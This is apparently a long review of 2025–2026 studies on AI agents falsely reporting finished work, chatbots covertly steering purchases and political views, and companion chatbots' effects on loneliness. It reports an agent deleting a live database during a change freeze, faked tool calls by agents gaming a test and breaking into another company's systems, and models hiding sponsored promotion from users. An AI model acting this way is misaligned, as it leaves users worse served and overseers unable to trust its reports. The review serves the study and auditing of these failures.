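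Guo and colleagues call the behavior "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their managers, but they accept that it can occur without intent to deceive. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call the same mismatch "unfaithfulness" because the term implies nothing about intent. The evidence of deception would be stronger if an agent made false claims mainly when it expected nobody to check.

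The cause of a false report makes no difference to a customer without a refund, but it affects which checks will work. A mistaken agent will usually leave accurate records, while one that is trying to pass inspection may falsify them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

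### Late discoveries and missing rates

Users may not discover that an agent's report was false until long after the agent has stopped work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities that discuss AI. One user had relied on an agent's report about changes to 15 files, and later discovered that the agent had left one of them unchanged. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure by an agent. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, including 679 in which an agent misreported its own actions.

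The 2.7% figure (4,367 divided by 163,487) isn't a failure rate, because the total counts posts, many of them about other things, and nobody knows how many tasks their writers had given to agents. Like complaints, posts leave out undiscovered failures, and they probably overrepresent dramatic ones. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

Asking people to remember failures has similar problems. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, and only half could describe a specific failure without prompting. None of them mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who read a description of it said it had happened to them. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the number of Reddit reports of each kind was almost unrelated to the share of people who said they had experienced it.

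The users expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. People who said they had experienced a particular failure rated it as easier to notice than other people did, but this may be because anyone who experienced it without noticing would have answered that it had never happened to them.

A company that runs agents could estimate how often they falsely report success by checking a random sample of their finished tasks. If it checked 400 tasks and found 20 false successes, the estimate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. This would work even if no customer had complained.

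### True reports of poor results

An agent can also report a bad result accurately. If it sells someone's bicycle for $38 and says so, researchers who compare its report with the records will find nothing wrong. They need a counterfactual to discover that a better agent would have got $65.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and received a $100 budget. The agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting the employees. They traded in four parallel versions of the market, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

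Because the same people offered the same goods in every version, Anthropic could estimate what the weaker agent cost them. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku agreed to sell a broken bicycle for $38, while Opus got $65 for the same bicycle.

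The employees then rated their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If everyone had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

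Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, Haiku's losses in the two roles would cancel out in the average. But satisfaction ratings, which don't have this problem, also showed no clear difference between the models. The experiment had too few people to rule out that some noticed a little. Participants could also compare four sets of results, while an ordinary customer with only one agent would see a single price and have nothing to compare it with.

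Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment in which employees' agents traded books, also measured what each person wanted. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and after a five-minute chat their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. An agent can therefore bargain competently, report truthfully and still get its user the wrong book. An agent that steered its user towards sponsored products could also report every purchase accurately.

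### Receipts, state checks and undo periods

A receipt is evidence that an agent attaches to its report. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should list the exact version of the work it covers, the conditions of any test, the record that supports each claim and anything left unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The agent should have reported that the plugin had passed only the stand-in test.

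Genuine receipts can still support the wrong conclusion. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version of the software. The faked tool calls that METR found are a reason for receipts to come from a separate system that the agent can't alter. Longer reports also take more time to read, and Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether receipts help people make better decisions.

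An independent state check avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on the agent's report. After an agent reports a refund, a program can look for the payment and alert someone if it isn't there. For a file review, it can list the files that the agent never opened. But somebody has to define in advance what a finished task looks like, which is simple for a refund but much harder for a request to improve a report or tidy up a program.

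Developers can also try to catch a false report before the user sees it. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of three small open-weight models. When the detector estimated a high risk of a false report, it prompted the agent to review its evidence. This cut false reports of completion by 40.6% on average. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

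An undo period gives users a set time to reverse what an agent has done. The case for one comes mainly from incidents. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analyzed 695 incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, then truthfully reported that it had done so without permission. The deletion was complete by the time the founder learned of it, so a delay before it became permanent would have made the report much more useful.

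An undo period does not help a customer if the agent never issued their refund, because there is no action to reverse. It would not have helped most sellers in Project Deal either, because they would have had to realize that the price was poor. When an agent reports a wrong action as a success, an undo period helps only if an independent check finds the mistake before the period ends.

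## Experiments on hidden steering of purchases and opinions

An AI can steer people without telling them anything false. It can praise one product and describe its rivals in one plain sentence each, or give the arguments for only one side of a political question. The user gets a helpful reply and has no reason to complain. Researchers use randomized trials to test whether this bias changes what people buy or believe.

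### Where a lean comes from

A model's developer, or a company that builds a shopping assistant on the model, can deliberately bias its answers with a hidden instruction in the system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently nudged them to. Anyone who can read the system prompt alongside the conversation can see this steering, but the user sees only the recommendation.

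Outsiders can also bias an AI system's recommendations. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites an experiment in which manipulated web pages made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. A log might include the text of such a page, but it could look like any other source to the developer.

A model can also have a bias that nobody chose, picked up from its training data or its history with a user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 people. Some of them wanted to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it, and 75% of this group sent the letter. Eleven of those who sent it still said they wanted to cancel, while the others may have come to prefer suspension or settled for it. When the assistant objected openly instead,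 fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. The experiment was designed to produce the switch from cancelling to suspending, but in a separate test of six models, some changed the requested work because of what had come earlier in the conversation.

Someone reading that log could compare the request with the letter. A slant in emphasis is harder to find, because each answer may be reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only across many answers. Even then, according to Qiu and Mei, paid framing is hard to distinguish from a model's own bias, since both affect what an answer stresses and omits. A reader might find the slant in the logs, but would need the company's instructions and contracts to tell whether anyone had ordered it.

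### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested deliberate steering on 2,012 American eBook readers. Each participant chose one book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books it showed as "sponsored". The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and a person choosing blindly would have taken one about 20% of the time.

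Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others talked to an AI agent that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering. The score below is the average across participants.

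| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI agent that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI agent told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI agent told to promote sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

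The gap between 22.4% and 61.2% reflects two changes. Replacing the search page with a conversation added 4.4 points, which could be chance. Replacing neutral descriptions with promotion added the other 34.4 points. All five models followed the instruction to promote, with no clear differences between them.

Hiding the promotion made it less effective, but about 14 more people in every 100 still chose a sponsored book than with the neutral agent. Only 14.6% of them reported any bias.

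Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, but judging by the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from none to a cut of about 12 points. Even a 12-point cut would leave most of the promotion's effect in place. The comparison is also imperfect because Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabeled version in January and the labeled one in February, on different people.

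The transcripts show how the agents steered people toward sponsored books. When not told to hide their aim, they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, linked it to the reader's tastes, and added caveats to the alternatives. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't assign the caveats at random, so they can't be sure the caveats caused the choice. The agents rarely made outright false claims, so a fact-checker reading the logs would have found little to object to. Someone who didn't know which books were sponsored would have seen an enthusiastic assistant giving its opinions of novels.

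It is less clear how much the steering hurt anyone. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents had created genuine conviction. But about two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. Most of them probably didn't care much which book they had picked, so they may have been easier to steer than someone choosing a mortgage would be.

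When people learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose agent had promoted books, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Before they were told, people who had used an agent were more satisfied with the experience than people who had used search, so a company relying on satisfaction ratings would have had no warning.

Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short user request for a table largely undid sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table gives every option the same columns, which makes the alternatives harder to neglect. However, the user has to think to ask for one.

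### Eight weeks of arguments about basic income

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly steer people's political views during everyday use. They built one with common features such as web search and voice. They recruited registered voters, three-quarters of them from California, and 3,160 people entered the experiment after four weeks of getting used to the chatbot.

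The issue was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,422 people to a chatbot with a private instruction to argue against their existing view. The chatbot was supposed to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the discussion had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, the researchers assigned 632 of these people to a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

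Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.069 SD.

One reason it was so small is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave all groups an economics news story and suggested topics of conversation, which raised the total to 60%. The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect, so it averages in the 40% who were never exposed. If the chatbot had no effect on them, the effect on the others was:

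0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

Velez and colleagues' estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted only people to whom the chatbot had clearly argued its assigned side. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, so they divided by 0.51 instead of 0.60.

By either estimate, the people who encountered the argument changed their opinions less than a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

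Timing probably also matters. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average covert effect was 0.099 SD, although these people weren't chosen at random. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have remained after four weeks.

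In an earlier side experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot over nine days in July. A randomly chosen half of the 4,423 participants got a version with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced version. The hidden instruction shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (SD). The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to 0.03 SD, which could be chance, after about nine weeks.

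| What people experienced | Shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert instruction, including people never exposed | 0.034 SD |
| The same, per person exposed, if the rest were unaffected | 0.057 SD |
| An assigned discussion of social media with a hidden lean | 0.168 SD |
| One open argument about basic income | 0.36 SD |

The side experiment covered a different issue, and the researchers had not registered its design in advance, so the comparison with basic income is rough. Still, it suggests that a hidden lean can have a noticeable effect when people discuss the subject at length.

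People who had the covert version sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot about as much, so neither usage figures nor a question about trust would have revealed the instruction. When asked more specific questions, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more intent on persuading them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are visible only because the study had a comparison group, and they might be smaller among ordinary users, since all participants had been told that they might encounter persuasive information.

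### Why shoppers moved further than voters

A shopper who asks an AI for a book has already raised the subject, so the AI can promote a title in its first reply. But political subjects seldom come up. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion appeared in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections.

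The shoppers also had few existing preferences to give up. They chose straight away from books the agent presented, which they might never have heard of. By contrast, nearly all the voters started with an opinion on basic income, and the chatbot always took the other side.

The effect on political opinions looks closer to the effect on purchases when people discuss the political subject openly. The open conversation moved support for the $1,500 payment by 21 points, and promotion added 34 points to sponsored book choices. The outcomes are too different to compare exactly, but both effects are far larger than the 1 point from covert remarks.

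People also encounter AI-written opinions in search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw none, and a summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle. A summary can favor one side even if nobody instructed the AI to do so, because any short summary leaves something out.

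### What a small average adds up to

A shift of 1 percentage point may be trivial to each user but important to a country. If 10 million voters used a chatbot with a covert instruction like this one, a 1-point shift would add 100,000 supporters to the developer's side, enough to decide a close vote. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from 1.6 points away from the developer's side to 3.7 points toward it, or from 160,000 supporters lost to 370,000 gained. A trial would need far more people to narrow that range much.

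Real users would probably also encounter covert arguments less often, because Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and suggested economic topics to them. There is also no evidence that the effect builds up, since weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no upward trend. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for covert arguments encountered more than twice as many as those with few openings, but the shift in their opinions was no larger.

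A developer could bias a chatbot's answers on many issues at once instead of repeating one argument. If the effects were independent, biasing answers on 20 issues would produce 20 small shifts in public opinion. Users would be unlikely to notice that their views had moved 0.05 points on a five-point scale, even on all 20 issues. But outsiders would also have many more answers in which to find the bias.

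Velez and colleagues argue that most research overstates the danger, because nearly all earlier experiments paid people to have a political conversation with a chatbot, which people rarely do in everyday use. Brief remarks from a chatbot do little to change opinions, and a company that made its chatbot push harder would risk being noticed and losing customers. Any covert argument must also appear in the chatbot's replies, where auditors can look for it. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. They also quote Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments found that long, information-dense conversations were the most persuasive, but who doubted that people would choose to have them outside a study.

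This is a good argument against the fear that a few hidden sentences could swing an electorate. It is weaker against more determined efforts, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, no special training and no slanted sources to draw on. Audits could also miss this kind of steering, because the instruction told the chatbot to oppose each participant's own view, and an auditor with a new account and no known opinions might never have triggered it. The 21-point effect of open argument still applies to people who ask a chatbot about politics, however few they are.

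### Suggestions that people write into their own text

Writing assistants make suggestions on whatever subject the user is writing about. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant whose suggestions favored one side, and compared with people who wrote without AI, they were twice as likely to argue for that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

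*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favored, and most participants were unaware of the bias.

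Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also moved people more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people having written the biased views themselves. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. If that secondhand figure is right, it is about the same as the 0.49 points in Velez and colleagues' open conversation. In both studies, researchers assigned the subject and asked for opinions straight afterwards, so the effect may fade.

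Users can be influenced even if they reject every suggestion they disagree with. The writers in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. Suppose a writer would agree with three arguments for a policy and three against it, and the assistant suggests only the three in favor. The writer can agree with every suggestion and still finish with a one-sided essay. In a usage log, the high acceptance rate would look like a sign that the assistant had served the writer well. *Reactive Writers* doesn't establish cause and effect, but it offers an explanation for the shifts that the randomized experiments found.

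### Advertising that a label can't mark

Qiu and Mei distinguish four ways an advertiser could influence an AI's users. Only the first reliably involves something that can be labeled "Sponsored", such as a product or a link.

| What the advertiser influences | Example | Difficulty for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Which product the AI mentions | A reply recommends a particular treadmill | A label can mark the product, but not what the reply would otherwise have recommended |
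| How the AI frames a subject | A tired user hears about vitamin deficiency instead of changes in lifestyle | No single phrase is the advertisement |
| What the user does next | An agent looks for hotels on one travel site and ignores its rival | The user may never see the choice |
| What the user comes to prefer | An assistant favors the same brand over months of conversations | No single reply causes the change |

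Users often miss even the first kind when the advertisement is part of the answer. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49% of users did not notice such advertisements. They have much less evidence about the other three kinds, and say that direct evidence of companies shaping users' long-term preferences through AI is limited.

They define commercial influence as a comparison with what would have happened without it:

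influence = chance that the user ends up with the product with the sponsor's involvement − chance without it

An auditor could estimate part of this steering by asking the same question many times with the sponsorship on and off. Suppose a chatbot suggests vitamin supplements to tired users in 40% of replies when a supplement maker is paying and in 25% when nobody is. The payment has added 15 percentage points, even though each reply may be defensible on its own. Usually, though, only the company running the chatbot can turn the sponsorship off. An outsider has to guess what a neutral answer would look like, and answers vary from one attempt to the next.

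Advertisers may no longer need to reach a person when an AI agent does the shopping. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines services that place ads in the material an agent reads while working, where its user doesn't see them. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but favored products the shopping platform had endorsed. This would give sellers a reason to pay for unlabeled influence.

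### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries with ads, more than 100,000 advertisers and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

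Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's advertising rules between March and August, when the company began to allow some advertisements for health and financial products. Bad advice on these subjects can do serious harm, and people often fail to recognize it.

According to Qiu and Mei, as of May 2026 Microsoft placed advertisements below Copilot's answers, and Google placed them above, below and, in some countries, within its AI search summaries. Perplexity listed products but said that sellers couldn't pay to appear, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described selling space inside the text of an answer.

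EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI places advertisements below ChatGPT's replies and selects them with a separate system from the one that writes the replies. These advertisements resemble the sponsored placements in Salvi and colleagues' experiment more than the agent that promoted books, so the 61.2% figure is not an estimate of their effect.

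A newer advertising format comes closer to these experiments. In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. These users have chosen to talk to a seller, and a label identifies it as one. But in the book experiment, 55.5% of people who had been warned and shown labels still chose a sponsored book.

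Outside researchers have started to audit ChatGPT's ads. A study published in August used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income profiles were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. It is harder to test whether the ads influence ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could put the same questions to free accounts and to the more expensive plans, which have no ads, but the plans may also differ in other ways. OpenAI could avoid this problem by turning ads off for randomly chosen free users and publishing how often each group's answers recommend advertisers' products.

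## Long-term studies of loneliness and emotional reliance

Loneliness and emotional reliance on AI usually take weeks or months to develop. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort or company so much that its absence is distressing or it displaces other people. Surveys can follow people for a year or more, but they can't establish that a chatbot caused a change. Randomized trials can, but most have lasted only two to four weeks. Some trials give people a chatbot and others take one away, and their results appear at first to differ.

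### Surveys that follow people for a year

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions.

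A panel study asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, so it can show which change came first. In one such study, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use no longer predicted a clear fall in connection. Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image that chatbot use would be slow to change. The link from use to isolation could also be partly due to chance. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution about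 drawing strong conclusions from them.

Heavy chatbot use could cause loneliness by taking up evenings that someone would have spent with friends, or lonely people could use chatbots more because they're available when nobody else is. Something else could also cause both, but one sooner than the other. Suppose someone moves to a new city in January, starts chatting with an AI in the spring, and has lost touch with their old friends by autumn. A panel study would show chatbot use rising before loneliness, even if the chatbot had made no difference. Folk and Dunn asked about moves, breakups and other major events to reduce this problem, but a survey can't cover everything that might cause both.

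Even if use and loneliness do increase each other, they won't necessarily spiral. Suppose that becoming 1 SD lonelier raises a person's chatbot use by 0.1 SD after four months, and that each extra SD of use raises loneliness by 0.1 SD after another four. These numbers are invented. After eight months, the loop has added this much to the original 1 SD:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD

Both links would have to be far stronger for loneliness to run out of control.

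### A year with companion characters

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters such as heroes, mentors and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship at the second survey, even after accounting for who had originally come for company. This suggests that reliance can grow out of use that began for other reasons.

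People who were using the app heavily at the time of the second survey had lower well-being than their first answers would have predicted, and they spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. How much people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later well-being.

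However, the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether people first chatted more with AI and then saw less of their friends, or the other way round. For example, someone might have started chatting more after their closest friend moved abroad.

The estimated effects are also small. A person whose use was 1 SD heavier scored about 0.08 SD lower on well-being, and reduced in-person contact accounts for about 0.02 SD of that difference. The paper's abstract says reduced contact mainly explained the link, but by these figures it explained between a quarter and a third of it. The other 0.06 SD was not statistically significant once the model included contact, which doesn't mean it was zero.

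Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The team corrected for this statistically, but a correction cannot show what happened to the people who did not return. If many of them were heavy users who were content, the study would make companion chatbots look worse than they are.

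### Trials that give people a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial can establish only the effects of these assigned conditions.

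In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

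Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic and set a daily minimum of five minutes, but participants chose how much longer to talk. Comparing heavy users with light users is therefore no better than a survey at separating cause from effect, even though the data come from a trial. Because everyone talked to ChatGPT, the trial also could not show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

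Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, criticize the first version because the changes in its participants might also have happened to people without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, the participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less.

In their own trial, they randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

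The results are good evidence that three weeks of Replika doesn't make the average person much lonelier, but the trial was too small to rule out a small effect. With the 155 people who finished, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would take about 1,600 people in each group.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a third trial, in which 296 first-semester university students were assigned to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student. Others texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate their feelings and check in on them. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

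UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on students who texted a stranger, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote in a journal. Only those who texted a stranger were less lonely afterwards, and 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students felt less negative after chatting than after journaling.

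Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. In a review of the research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could have favored the human partners, and so could a lack of memory in Sam.

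The researchers stress that they did not find the chatbot harmful. A student who texts Sam instead of a classmate misses the friendship that might have developed, but this loss depends on having a classmate to text. The same chatbot might do more good for an isolated older person.

### Setting a chatbot's friendliness by degrees

Chatbots differ in how strongly they encourage users to see them as friends, and developers can change this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this behavior in measured steps, much as a drug trial gives different groups different doses.

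A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another such list, a steering vector, which represents the direction from cold, formal replies to warm ones that joke, claim feelings and show an interest in the user. While the model writes, software adds some multiple of this vector to the model's own numbers:

new internal state = original internal state + λ × steering vector

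The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model (Llama 3.1 70B) is. At 0, the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it friendlier and negative values make it colder. The team used five settings from −1 to +1. In a preliminary test with 297 people, friendliness rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent. A written instruction to be friendly would have been harder to adjust by degrees, and participants could have overridden it in conversation.

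The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings. They talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal and emotional subjects or politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants. The table compares friendly models (λ above 0) with cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

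| What participants reported | Friendly compared with cold | How it changed over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 points | The friendly models' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| The model was helpful | No clear difference | Little change |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with friendly models |
| They were sad when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with friendly models |
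| They intended to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Asked only before and after |

Over time, people liked the friendly models less and the cold ones more, but grew sadder about saying goodbye. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between liking something and wanting it, which researchers also see in addictions. After the four weeks, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model. People who had talked to a model for a month had twice the odds of doing so as people who had talked to one once, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

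There is evidence of growing attachment, but it is modest. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, and the extra rise with friendlier models was barely statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the AI had gone up or down, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Some people would fall into that group through random variation in their answers, so 23% is not a rate of dependence. The comparison between models is more informative, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 given a friendly model instead of a cold one.

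Whether a model was friendly or cold made little difference to people's emotional or social health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between the two groups was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD in favor of the friendly models and could easily be chance. Friendly models lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

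People assigned to emotional conversations ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to conversations about politics. They did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit more than a direct harm. This inference is weaker because the one-conversation group came from a separate study. For the same reason, the trial is much better evidence about the effects of a chatbot's friendliness than about the effects of using one at all.

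### What first impressions miss

Developers often train models on ratings that people give after a brief exchange. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, ratings from the first session would have overstated the friendly models' later lead in engagement. The lead was 11 points in the first session and 4 points later, shrinking by about 0.36 points per session. At that pace, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, though the trend may have leveled off.

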